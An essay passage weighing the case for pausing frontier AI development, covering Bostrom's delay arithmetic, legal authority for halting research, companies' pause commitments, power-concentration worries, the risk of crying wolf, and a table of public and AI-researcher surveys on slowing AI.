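On Bostrom's numbers, a six-month delay gives each person alive today about a 1.2% chance of dying before the launch. For the delay to be worthwhile for them, it has to lower the risk of catastrophe by roughly 1.2 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the delay must remove about an eighth of it. There should be good reason to think that the risk is substantial and that the planned work will reduce it, but nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.

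PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible one. The advice makes sense for preparations that require little sacrifice, such as building a way to verify a pause. It is a much weaker reason for a halt that requires a large sacrifice, since someone can always imagine an earlier deadline.

Courts already deal with a similar problem. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on limited evidence if the harm would be irreparable, but an order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A longer injunction requires a hearing and a stronger case. Governments could treat AI pauses the same way, allowing a short emergency halt on thin evidence and requiring a higher standard for each extension. This would let officials act before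 they were certain while protecting developers from an indefinite pause based on weak evidence.

### Who may stop lawful research

A company may stop its own research, and a funder may refuse to pay for someone else's. A government that forces research to stop needs a legal basis, and must give its reasons publicly and allow appeals. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and allows limits only if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. Limits on large training runs are easier to defend than limits on ideas, because they affect a few companies and leave most researchers free to work and publish.

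Companies' own promises provide a narrower basis for a pause. In an August 2026 letter, which thezvi reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause, and quoted each company's earlier commitment to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. The demand is fair because the companies chose those conditions themselves. But a senator can't enforce those commitments, and Anthropic had already dropped its own in February.

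Many critics worry that any authority strong enough to enforce a slowdown would itself be dangerous. Bostrom warns that it could make the world more totalitarian. PauseAI's proposal shows why they worry, since it would punish countries that broke a treaty, with sanctions if possible and military force in extreme cases. Limits could also protect the companies already at the frontier, depending on how officials wrote them and used their powers.

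Samuel Hammond replies that an uncoordinated race could concentrate power far more. If one company automated its research and pulled far ahead, voters and competitors might have no way to restrain it. He suggests a voluntary industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow antitrust exemptions, to coordinate delays and pay for independent checks. Since both courses could concentrate power, the useful comparison is how easily the public could remove whoever held it. An authority with a narrow remit, an expiry date and court oversight is easier to remove than a company with a secret lead.

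Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead over rivals by working on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide ban would be the hardest to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, he thinks both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

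### Crying wolf

Each warning that seems unfounded makes the next one less persuasive. Bostrom says this could happen if a pause came so early that people decided it was pointless, or if people ignored a call for a pause and no disaster followed. The 2023 letter has partly had the second effect, since companies passed GPT-4's level long ago without a catastrophe.

Dismissing a warning because nothing happened is often unfair to the people who gave it. If they said the risk was 10%, they should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten. But the public rarely hears the percentage, and a campaigner who calls every new model an emergency gives people little reason to listen when one is. A warning is easier to judge afterwards if the people giving it say what evidence would justify a pause and what evidence would end it.

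A pause can also last too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, another short delay always looks sensible, and a temporary pause gradually becomes permanent. PauseAI responds by stating in advance what would end the pause, but its condition, provable safety, may be impossible to meet.

### What the public and AI researchers want

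Surveys help show whether people would accept a pause, though not whether a pause is wise. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause soon after the 2023 letter. Gallup, YouGov and the Future of Life Institute asked broader questions in 2025. The largest survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a smaller one in 2025.

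| Survey | Sample and date | What it asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov, for the campaign group ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
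| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe, or never |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers in the whole survey, October 2023 | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity | 35% slower, 27% current pace, 38% faster |
| AAAI | 475 respondents, mostly academics, published March 2025 | Halt research aimed at AGI until people can fully control it | About 30% agreed |

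The public seems to favor caution much more than researchers do. Researchers know more about the technology, but many have careers that depend on it, so neither group's answer should simply override the other's. All of these surveys predate the incidents of July 2026, which may have changed opinions in both groups.

The wording of the polls probably affected their results a great deal. Gallup's respondents chose between safety and speed, and most people will choose safety when the alternative is an abstract rate of development. Two of the other polls came from organisations that campaign for limits on AI. No question to the public covered possible deaths from a delay or how long a delay people would accept. The public polls were also limited to the United States and Britain, while many of the people with most to gain from earlier medical advances live in poorer countries.
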